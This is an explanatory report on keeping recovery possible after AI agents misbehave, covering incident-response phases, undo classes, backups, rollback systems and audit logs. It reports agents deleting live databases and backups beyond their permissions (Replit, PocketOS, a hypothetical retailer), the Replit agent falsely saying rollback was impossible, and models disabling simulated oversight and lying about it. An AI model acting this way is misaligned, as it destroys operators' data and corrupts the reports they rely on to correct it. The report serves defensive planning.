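# Keeping Recovery Possible After an AI System Misbehaves

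## What recoverability is and what it requires

Recoverability is, roughly, whether an organisation can still put things right after an AI system it runs has misbehaved. An AI model is produced by training and consists of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act on files, accounts, networks or other systems. Recoverability has become a practical question because companies now deploy agents. While a chatbot that goes wrong usually leaves behind a bad answer, an agent can delete files, send payments and create new accounts.

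Suppose a retailer assigns an agent to remove duplicate customer records from a test database. At 2:00 a.m., the agent finds a credential (a password, key or token that a computer accepts as proof of identity) for the live systems, logs in and starts deleting records there, which its instructions did not allow. At 2:15, an alert reaches the on-call engineer, who wakes two colleagues. They need to find out whether they can restore the deleted records, whether the agent has started a second copy of itself, and whether canceling the credential will stop it. They also need to know whether any of them is allowed to take the shop offline. The agent can write to the server that holds the log of its actions, so the log may not be reliable. The same credential also opens the storage volume that holds the only intact backup, which the agent could mistake for a duplicate and delete.

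### The phases of incident response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to handling such incidents, SP 800-61. Its 2012 edition set out four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. The third phase is usually split into three separate steps. Containment stops the incident from spreading, which for the retailer means cutting off the agent's access. Eradication removes whatever would let the incident recur, such as an account the agent created. Recovery returns the records and the shop to normal use.

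Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced the four phases with six functions in the current revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation; Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. They did so because incidents had changed. In 2012 most were narrow, and responders finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so response can no longer be the occasional job of a separate team.

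The examples in the NIST guide all involve a human attacker, but the legal definition it uses is wider and includes violations of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies. The retailer's agent fits that definition even though no attacker was involved. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies nearly the same sequence to catastrophic AI incidents and stresses the order of the middle steps, because responders who relax containment before they have removed the threat have to start again.

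All of this assumes, as security engineers do, that prevention sometimes fails. Nelson and colleagues observe that organisations cannot control how or when adversaries attack, and can be sure only that "another incident is inevitable". According to Route Fifty's *How to plan for after the hack* (2016), NIST had drafted a separate recovery guide as people came to accept that nobody can prevent every event. In the draft, NIST advised organisations to do much of the planning and documentation before anything happens.

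The usual engineering answer is defence in depth, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as multiple independent, overlapping layers, so that when one fails others still work. The retailer's backup was supposed to be a second, independent layer, but one credential opens both the backup and the live database, so a single failure can damage the data and remove the means of restoring it. A company that expects prevention to fail now and then can lose a good deal and still repair the rest if it keeps its backups, its records and the ability to stop the agent. These therefore need more protection than the ordinary systems around them.

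The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when experimenters confronted them. Because the instruction was extreme and the oversight was simulated, the tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. An agent can also damage the means of recovery without any tendency to disable oversight. For example, a clean-up job with too many permissions can delete backups along with duplicate files.

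### The definition, and three things it is not

A system is recoverable when responders can still return it to an acceptable state, with acceptable effort and losses, using means the AI does not control.

The word "still" matters because recoverability can change over time. The retailer's database may be recoverable at 2:15 but not at 2:45, with no sign of the change on the engineers' screens. "Means the AI does not control" excludes any remedy that relies on the agent's cooperation or on tools the agent can alter. The acceptable state can differ from the state before the incident. If responders cannot achieve restoration, an exact return to the earlier state, they may settle for a compensating action, such as a refund, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. Recoverability is also partly a judgement about cost. The retailer might be able to retype every customer record from paper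 invoices, but doing so could bankrupt it.

"Recoverability" already has narrower uses. The American research organisation MITRE (2022) applies it to rebuilding an organisation's most urgent services from a "clean slate" after destructive malware, and points out that many existing remedies assume certain other services are already running. For example, engineers may have a good backup but be unable to restore it because the restore tool needs the company login system, which is also down. Nelson and colleagues list recoverability among the factors responders may use to decide which incident to handle first.

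Recoverability applies to a whole incident, so it differs from the reversibility of any one action. The retailer's database might keep each deleted record for a day, which makes any single deletion easy to reverse. But fifty thousand deletions, mixed with genuine new orders and spread over several accounts, may still be impossible to sort out in time. An incident can also be recoverable even if it includes an irreversible action, such as sending an email, as long as an apology settles the matter.

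Nor is it resilience, the capacity to go on working under damage. A shop that copies its database to a second site every few seconds will keep selling when the first site burns down. It will also copy every wrongful deletion to the second site within seconds. (Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" more widely, to include hardening infrastructure in advance so that people can still contain an AI system at all.)

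For AI, the most important distinction is between recoverability and corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction from the people in charge of it. An agent that halts at the first request is corrigible, but it may already have deleted the only backup. Engineers can recover without lasting harm from an agent that resists every correction if it is inside a sealed test environment and they have a saved copy of that environment, because they can switch the environment off and load the copy. Corrigibility makes a response faster and easier, but the definition of recoverability leaves it out because responders have no good way to verify a disposition during an incident, least of all in a system that has just departed from its instructions.

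### Six conditions

Whether the retailer's engineers can recover depends on six things being true when they act:

1. They can undo the effects of the agent's actions, or offset them.
2. They have a trustworthy record of what the agent did.
3. Every running copy of the agent, and every copy of the weights from which someone could restart it, is within their reach.
4. They have a stop that works.
5. Someone has the authority to use the stop, and will use it.
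6. A known-good state remains, meaning a version of the software, data, credentials or model that they have good reason to trust.

Most of these have counterparts in ordinary security practice. Nelson and colleagues give high priority to creating, protecting, maintaining and testing backups, and tell responders to check a backup for signs of compromise before restoring from it. They describe logs as vital to detection, response and recovery. They expect an incident policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment.

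The third condition changes most when the intruder is an AI system. Conventional responders also have to search beyond the machines they know about, and Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely elsewhere. With AI, a stray copy of the weights can become a working system again on someone else's hardware. What responders must find depends on their role. A retailer that rents its model from a developer only has to find its own agent's sessions, while the developer must also account for the weights.

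Systems engineering offers a way to check this list. It treats control as a loop in which someone receives information, issues a command and sees the process respond. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes four ways the loop can fail. The controller may take an unsafe action despite correct information, which is a failure of the people in the fifth condition. The information may be corrupt, late or wrong, which is a failure of the record. The command may be right but not properly carried out, which means there was no working stop. Or the command may arrive but the process may not respond as expected, as when the engineers halt one copy of the agent and another keeps running. The scheme does not cover the first and last conditions, because it is concerned only with getting the process to behave again, and the retailer's customer records would still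 be missing after that.

The conditions also depend on one another. Without a record they can trust, the engineers cannot tell whether last night's backup predates the agent's first change, and so whether it is known-good. In practice, the conditions may also conflict. Some organisations move an attacker into a monitored environment to gather evidence, which improves the record but postpones containment. Nelson and colleagues, who describe this practice, caution that the delay can be dangerous.

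### The timing condition

The six conditions describe a moment, and the engineers need them to hold until they have finished acting. That gives an inequality, with every time counted from the agent's first harmful action:

> detection delay + decision delay + execution delay < time until the first unrepairable loss

The detection delay ends when the alert reaches someone, the decision delay when someone orders a stop, and the execution delay when the last running copy has stopped. Eradication and repair come afterwards and may take weeks without violating the inequality, though they add to the cost.

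At the retailer, the alert took 15 minutes. If the engineers need 30 minutes to agree on what is happening and find a manager who will approve a shutdown, and 5 more to carry it out, the total is 15 + 30 + 5 = 50 minutes. At its present pace, the agent will reach the backup volume 40 minutes after it started, so the shutdown comes 10 minutes too late. If the company had agreed beforehand that any alert of this kind pauses the agent automatically after 10 minutes unless someone overrides it, the total would be 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 minutes, and the backup would survive with 10 minutes to spare. The engineers could then take as long as they need to decide what to do. The drawback of the rule is that a false alarm will sometimes stop legitimate work.

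The 40-minute limit deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It depends on the agent keeping its pace and taking the storage volumes in order. The true limit is the time of the earliest unrepairable loss, including any that nobody has thought of, so an overlooked loss can only make the limit earlier. If the agent sent customer data to an outside server at minute 20, for example, the true limit would be 20 minutes.

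Suppose the engineers roughly estimate that the first unrepairable loss is equally likely to come at any moment between minutes 20 and 60. The 50-minute response then has a one in four chance of succeeding, and the 30-minute response has a three in four chance. To be sure of success, they would have to finish in under 20 minutes. Deciding faster would not be enough, because detection and execution alone take 20 minutes. They would have to speed up one of those steps or delay the loss, for instance with a backup that nobody can delete for a day.

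The inequality derives from Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998). His formula is P > D + R, meaning that the time a protection holds must exceed the time needed to detect an attack and respond to it. In his example of a jewellery shop, the window offers no protection, so P is zero, while detection and response together take 121 seconds, which gives robbers about two minutes to grab what they can. He adds that the thieves might cut the response circuits, which is another form of the retailer's problem with its backup.

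Lengthening P does not help by itself. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) reports a principle from Mary Lynn Garcia, the author of a textbook on physical protection: "delay without detection is not effective". For example, preventing anyone from deleting a backup for a day is of little use if the company reads its alerts once a week.

Separating the decision to respond from its execution is useful because either can fail even when detection works perfectly. In February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own flight and told ground control he had done so, but the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss fighter escort because the Swiss Air Force did not fly before 8:00 on weekdays (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017, *When to Invest in Security*). For AI incidents, the decision seems to be the weaker part. Somani, Friedman and colleagues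 (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so responders may spend the first part of the decision delay debating whether they have an emergency. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

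Gruetzemacher expects that some incidents could move too fast for humans to decide how to respond, and proposes setting up circuit-breakers in advance for accidental ones, modelled on trading halts in stock markets and emergency shutdowns in nuclear reactors. Nelson and colleagues likewise suggest that organisations consider automating some containment while still letting incident handlers act manually.

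There is little good data on how long the delays last in practice. The security company CrowdStrike promotes a rule under which the best organisations detect an intrusion within a minute, understand it within ten and eject the intruder within an hour, but that is a vendor's target. Farhang and Grossklags examined 1,795 malware and hacking incidents in a public database of breaches up to 2016. The database recorded an exact time to discovery for only 150 of them, with an average of 198 days. It recorded an exact time until data left the victim's systems for only five, ranging from two days to two months. In the four of these that also had an exact discovery time, the data had gone before anyone noticed. Five cases support almost no general conclusions, the intruders were human, and Farhang and Grossklags themselves call the state of such data insufficient. An organisation can time its own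 detection, decision and execution in drills, but it has to estimate the time until the first unrepairable loss.

### Where recovery ends

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The retailer's incident falls far short of this. Even if the backup is lost, the engineers can still stop the agent, so the company can suffer an unrecoverable loss while people remain in control. People can also lose control without an AI taking it from them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI would have this effect. An agent could cause it by wrecking the systems people use to respond.

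Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some of those who find catastrophic outcomes implausible argue that monitoring will identify dangerous behaviour and prevent it. But identifying the behaviour shortens only the first of the three delays, and prevention also depends on the other two. This is one reason to prepare a response even if catastrophe is as unlikely as the sceptics think.

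Definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as having "no clear path to regaining control". In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. They prefer to distinguish three degrees: a "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost; and "strict" loss of control is permanent, for which their example is human extinction.

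The 2026 definition is more useful here because it includes cost as well as impossibility. Shutting down a region's power supply might stop an AI system running in its data centres, but it might also kill people who depend on medical equipment. If nobody will order the shutdown for that reason, the system keeps running. Gruetzemacher bases his framework on the same distinction. Where regaining control would be extremely costly, he calls for a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. Where it would be impossible, he sees no use for a response plan, only for work done beforehand to make recovery possible, even if it would still be costly.

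## Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Some effects can be reversed by restoring an earlier state, while others can only be compensated for with another action. A few, such as publishing a trade secret, allow neither. A company that sorts its agent's possible actions into these groups in advance can decide which ones the agent may take on its own and which saved copies the company needs to keep.

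### Restoration, compensation and effects that allow neither

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agent actions into four groups. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it undoes the change exactly. Booking a ticket is compensable, because the agent can cancel the booking only by paying a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. The paper proves that some loss is unavoidable once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, and that after a conflicting irreversible action, nobody can fully meet the user's wishes.

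The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and it implies that a more capable model cannot make an agent's actions easier to undo after the fact, because the tools limit what can be undone. Companies can make undoing easier by adding a cancel function to a tool, making its changes reversible by default, or moving irreversible steps to the end of a job.

Exact restoration demands more than an undo button. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements:

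1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever has to undo the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's delivery address. A log containing the old address meets the first requirement but neither of the others. If the employee who supervises the agent cannot edit customer records, she has to find an administrator. If a courier has already collected a parcel with the wrong label, correcting the database will not bring the parcel back.

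Waghmare and Sufi build five classes on these requirements, each with a suggested rule for the agent:

| Class | What it covers | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
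| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical objects | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, or a loss that nobody can recover or compensate | Never act alone |

A person may still authorise an R4 action. The program assigns each action's class by looking up the tool and the details of the call, and treats any call it does not recognise as R4.

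The two schemes differ on email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. A correction works well for a wrong delivery date but can't undo the leak of a price list. R4 is therefore the safer default for a program that cannot judge what the email contains.

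Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They labelled 333 tools R0. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 R4 and only 31 R1. These are draft labels, written with AI assistance, and they count tools rather than how often agents use them.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft labels and 67 were more severe. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, but Sufi gave that rating to only two tools. Because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, the match rate does not measure the accuracy of the labels. The results still suggest that claims of exact restoration deserve the most suspicion. These claims also matter most, because R1 changes are the only ones the scheme lets an agent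 make without prior approval.

The right class can also depend on circumstances that can't be inferred from a tool's name. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved drafts and then reopened them. In the versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor.

### Snapshots, logs and sagas

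A snapshot is a saved copy of files, databases or machines at one moment. Restoring it is simple but erases any changes made since. Railway's *Backups*, a help page from a cloud-hosting company, describes a typical schedule in which daily copies are kept for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. A customer with only daily copies can lose up to a day's orders.

A write-ahead log closes most of that gap. The database records each change in the log before applying it to the data. With one full copy of the database and the log since then, engineers can replay the changes up to any later moment, such as 1:59 a.m., just before the retailer's agent started deleting records. Railway offers about four weeks of such restore points. They begin only with the first full copy after the customer switches the feature on, so switching it on after an incident is too late.

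Both methods return the whole database or file to an earlier moment, so they also undo any changes other people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files, making one edit to represent the agent's and then another to represent a colleague's. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

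They found similar problems in other systems. In the version-control system Git, the usual undo command removed a colleague's later contribution from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a before-and-after comparison would not have detected the loss. The tests did not cover simultaneous edits, which are harder. For the retailer, they suggest restoring the snapshot to a separate machine and copying back only the missing customer records, so that the night's genuine orders are kept.

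A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Transactions suit short jobs, but a long one can hold up everyone else who needs the same data. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas, which split a long job into short transactions, each paired with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trip for which the flight and hotel bookings succeed but the car booking fails. The system cancels the hotel and then the flight.

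The order in which steps are undone matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens an account for a supplier and then makes a purchase through it, someone has to cancel the purchase before closing the account. A saga also leaves its intermediate results visible to others while it runs, so an outsider may act on a step's result before the system cancels that step.

### Four actions and their deadlines

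Suppose another of the retailer's agents confuses two business clients, Alder Ltd and Alder & Sons. At 10:00 it replaces Alder Ltd's delivery address with that of Alder & Sons. At 10:01 it gives an employee of Alder & Sons access to Alder Ltd's order history. At 10:02 it pays a £900 courier's invoice that Alder & Sons owed. At 10:03 it emails Alder Ltd's prices to Alder & Sons. Someone at the retailer notices at 11:00.

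| Action | What responders can undo | Who can do it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the address | The whole change | Anyone allowed to edit the record | Until the last copy of the old address expires, or a parcel leaves with the wrong label |
| Grants access | The access, but not what the employee has already read or copied | An administrator | At any time, but fully only before the employee first uses it |
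| Pays the invoice | The whole payment before it settles; afterwards the retailer needs a refund | The finance department and the bank; after settlement, the courier | Until settlement |
| Sends the email | Nothing after delivery, though a request to delete it may limit the harm | The retailer can ask, but only Alder & Sons can delete its copy | Until delivery |

In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the address change is R1 if nobody outside has acted on it, the access right is R3 and the email is R4. The payment is R2 only if the retailer can count on getting the money back at a known cost. Zhai and colleagues treat a settled payment as irreversible. Settlement time depends on the bank and the type of payment, so the retailer should check it before letting an agent pay invoices.

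The retailer should revoke the access first, because the employee of Alder & Sons may be reading the order history at 11:00, and then try to stop the payment. Following a strict saga would be a mistake here, since it would deal with the email first and the address last. The four actions do not depend on one another, so responders can start with whichever deadline is nearest.

### Automatic compensation

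A saga requires a programmer to know the steps in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so Perera and colleagues designed RAC, software that assembles the compensation afterwards. It sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reads the log, finds a compensating tool for each completed call and runs these tools in reverse order. It gets each pairing, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", from the developer's settings or the tool's published description. If neither lists one, RAC uses a language model to find it.

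In customer-service simulations, an agent with RAC succeeded on 97% of airline tasks, compared with 82% for a similar agent without it. On telephone-company tasks, the rates were 99% and 45%. SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the whole job and its compensations beforehand, did about as well as RAC on these tasks. On one harder planning problem, SagaLLM used about 250,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), while RAC used about 10,000.

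The most relevant test required the agent to undo actions it had completed. It had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs, but failed in all three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Perera and colleagues suspect that the model hallucinated, or made things up. Three runs are too few to measure a success rate, but they give little reason to rely on automatic compensation without a person checking the result.

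RAC also treats a tool with no known compensating action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this as practical, because a command that prints text has no opposite, and raising an error at every such command would make the system unusable. But a tool that sends email has no opposite either, so RAC could report a complete rollback after a leak. Treating unknown calls as R4 errs the other way, by stopping harmless ones. For recovery, the cautious default is better, because an unnecessary question does much less harm than an undetected leak.

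RAC addresses failures more than misbehaviour. It starts when a tool reports an error or when a check written by the user finds a problem. At the retailer, each wrongful deletion ran without a database error, so only such a check could have triggered a rollback. RAC's log would still have given the engineers a list of actions to undo, provided the agent could not alter the log.

### Rewinding an agent's memory does not rewind the world

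While an agent works, its memory is mostly text: the instructions, the model's earlier outputs and tool results. Software can always cut this text back to an earlier point. Zhai and colleagues contrast this text with the state of the world, which software can only partly roll back.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewinds an agent's text and the files in its workspace together, as far as it can. The system saves both each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a short summary of what went wrong. The system then restores the text and files from that point and adds the summary. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%.

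When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the conversation without restoring the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding at all. The agent was then working from text that no longer matched its files. A responder who restores an agent's conversation but not its environment creates the same mismatch.

One test of AgentRewind shows the difference between restoring files and replacing them with similar ones. The agent had to repair a software library without changing six deliberately damaged test files. Without AgentRewind, it ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote all six. It later made new damaged files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals, so the task failed. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the bad command, kept its repairs to the library and finished the task.

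AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace and cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. For calls made before the chosen point, it takes the results from its log instead of running them again. Actions after that point are riskier because the agent may repeat them. If an agent sends a payment at step 40 and goes back to step 30, the money is still gone, and the restored text mentions the payment only if the summary does, so the agent may pay again.

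To address this problem, *ACRFence* (2026) proposes software that records every irreversible call and stores the record outside the agent's memory. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the record. If the agent tries to make the same payment to the same recipient, the software returns the recorded answer and no money moves. If the recipient differs, the software blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. It also warns about reused credentials, because a restored agent may try to use a one-time approval again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) calls the repeated action "Action Replay" and the reused approval "Authority Resurrection". The protection depends on the small model telling a repeated payment from a new one, and a mistake could lead to a bill being paid twice or left unpaid.

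In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to rewind. This is convenient for getting work done, but it helps with recovery after misbehavior only if responders can trigger the same rewind without the agent's help.

### The agent's false report at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

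The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced, it claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. Replit's guide, which The Stack quoted, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the option. Either way, a responder who believed the agent would have treated a repairable loss as final, and might have destroyed the data for good by building a new database over the old one. Responders should check with the storage system or its provider whether the data can be recovered, and leave the damaged storage untouched until they have an answer. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim.

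Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation probably matters most, because an agent confined to a development database has no live data to delete.

### When the agent can reach the backups

Lemkin's backups survived, but in April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, and appeared to delete the backups too. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says that a single request to Railway, which hosted the data, deleted the database and every backup on its storage volume.

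Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine that covered everything in the account. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could reverse them, but the agent used the API, the interface for programs, which carried out deletions immediately. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane also complained that the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

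The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway recovered the data. Crane wrote that the backups were gone, but Railway's Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, but Abdelwahab does not say whether the recovery came from them.

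PocketOS could not have counted on this outcome. Another customer lost a volume through the same API on 13 April and asked on Railway's support forum, in the thread *Postgress volume lost*, for any copy that might exist. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. A copy that only the provider can reach and might not restore is a weak basis for a recovery plan.

Four precautions would have put PocketOS in a better position, and each guards against a different weakness.

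Separate credentials limit the damage one mistake can do. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project and environment, and a token for the test environment could not have deleted the live volume. Backups need stricter separation. If they are kept in another account whose credential is not stored on any developer's machine, an agent that searches a developer's files will not find that credential.

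Immutable copies protect a company even when the separation fails. The storage service will not alter or delete such a copy before a set date, even if the request comes with a token that has every permission. The company pays for storage it cannot free early, and it may have trouble erasing a customer's data on request. An immutable copy also preserves any damage the agent did before the copy was made, so engineers still have to check whether it is safe to restore.

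Delaying deletion gives people time to notice a mistake before the data is permanently gone. Since the incident, Railway has also held API deletions for 48 hours, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), and it now delays the deletion of backups too. The delay has to cover every way of deleting data, since PocketOS lost its data through the one that had no delay. It also has to be longer than the company might take to notice a deletion, so 48 hours is too short for a company that checks nothing between Friday and Monday. The credential given to the agent must not allow the agent to shorten the delay.

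Restore drills show whether the other precautions work. Engineers restore a backup to a spare machine, time the process, check that the records are complete and run the application on them. If PocketOS had run a drill that assumed its whole volume was lost, it would have found that its backups would be lost too. Drills also give a company a realistic estimate of how long repair takes, which it needs when deciding how much downtime it can survive.

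### Whether asking for approval makes agents useless

An agent could also ask a person before it does anything irreversible. The usual objection is that an agent that keeps asking doesn't save anyone work. Waghmare and Sufi took recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the calls at which their gate would have paused for approval. The gate pauses for R2, R3 and R4 actions, so the count includes actions that someone could compensate.

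In 1,209 runs without an attack, the agent made 8,761 calls, and the gate would have paused 1,904 of them to ask the supervisor for approval. That is more than one call in five, or about 1.6 questions per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. The objection is therefore serious, and it gets stronger if a tired supervisor starts approving everything, because the pauses then take time and prevent nothing.

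Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the burden either. A simpler gate that paused at every change would have paused 1,895 times, slightly less often than Waghmare and Sufi's gate. Their gate did better in runs where the agent followed instructions planted by an attacker. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of these runs. Their gate would have paused at all 29 actions, and the simpler one at 18. The whole difference comes from treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak. A gate that paused only at high-severity actions would have paused just 1,087 times in the runs without an attack, but it would have caught only 9 of the 29 harmful actions.

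These counts come from replaying old runs in which nobody approved or refused anything. Many of the tasks were customer service, where the job itself is handling bookings and refunds. An agent that mostly edits files would presumably need fewer approvals, because saved copies can be used to undo many of its changes. In the recorded runs, however, saving a copy before eligible file edits removed only one of the 1,904 pauses. A gate limited to R4 would also pause the agent less often, but it would let the agent make changes that are hard to reverse.

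Refusing outright is simpler than asking, but the results are worse. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that blocks a call unless it can find a way to undo it. For each tool, a person writes down in advance what reverses it, how certain the reversal is and how much it loses. The gate looks for a sequence of undo steps, scores each step from 0 to 1 and compares the lowest score with a threshold of 0.80. A compensating step with a certainty of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, which just passes. A step that can't be undone scores 0, so the gate refuses the call.

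Kang and colleagues tried this with six models in three kinds of customer service. Task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points out of 1 on airline tasks. In retail, one stronger model fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and the gate blocked 150 of its attempts to process returns of delivered goods. Customers routinely ask for returns, so many of these refusals were probably wrong. The search for a way back may have contributed little to the airline gains, because a version that refused nearly every change gained about as much. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they may understate the value of the refusals.

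The objection is therefore strongest against blanket refusal, but it is still serious against asking every time. Companies can avoid much of the problem by changing the tools, as Zhai and colleagues recommend. An agent's emails and payments can wait in a queue until a person reviews them together, which replaces dozens of interruptions with one. Railway's 48-hour delay needs no approval. With it in place, the agent at PocketOS could still have deleted the volume without asking, but Crane could have reversed the deletion himself.

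## Records the AI cannot alter

Responders can undo an agent's actions only if they know what it did. They cannot rely on the agent to tell them, as the false report at Replit showed. They need a record that another system wrote and that the agent cannot change.

### What responders use the record for

Engineers at the retailer whose agent started deleting live customer records at 2:00 a.m. first have to find every system the agent touched. The alert pointed to the customer database, but the agent's credential also opened the backup volume and possibly other systems. Next they have to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's, because restoring an account that a customer had asked to close would be a new mistake. To choose a restore point, they need the time of the agent's first harmful change, which may be earlier than the one that set off the alert. If the agent corrupted some addresses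 at 1:40, a database restored to 1:59 still contains the wrong addresses. Finally, someone has to decide that the incident is over and the shop can reopen.

That decision requires the most complete record. A single entry can show that the agent reached the backup volume, but the engineers can conclude that it reached nothing else only if they know that no action is missing from the log.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves an asymmetry between refuting and confirming the claim that all of an agent's actions complied with a policy. One well-documented violation refutes the claim. But if the agent could have broken the policy without leaving a trace in any record outside its control, no sound method can confirm the claim from those records, because they would look the same whether or not it was true. The claim that the agent did nothing else is of the same kind.

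### What to record

| What to record | What responders learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and other text the agent received | Whether an instruction, or text planted in a document, set off the behaviour |
| The model's outputs | What the model tried to do, including attempts that other software refused |
| Tool calls, with their details and results | Which record, recipient or payment to deal with |
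| Versions of the model, tools and settings | Which other agents run the same faulty combination |
| The credential used | What to cancel, and what else it opens |
| Delegation between agents | Which other agents received part of the task |
| Network traffic | Contacts and transfers that did not go through a logged tool |

A log can list every action and still be of little use if it leaves out the details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data it returned. According to Zhao, a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit log. They include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. If the retailer knows only that its agent sent an email at 10:03, it doesn't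 know whom to ask to delete the message.

The log should also include failed attempts. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log leaves out the blocked attempt, it shows only an ordinary approved email, and nobody can tell that the agent may have been working around the policy.

### Completeness, integrity, availability and attribution

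A record is complete if it contains every relevant event. It has integrity if its entries have not changed since the logging system wrote them. It is available if responders can read it when they need to, and it supports attribution if each entry leads back to the agent, person and credential behind the action. A log can have any of these properties without the others.

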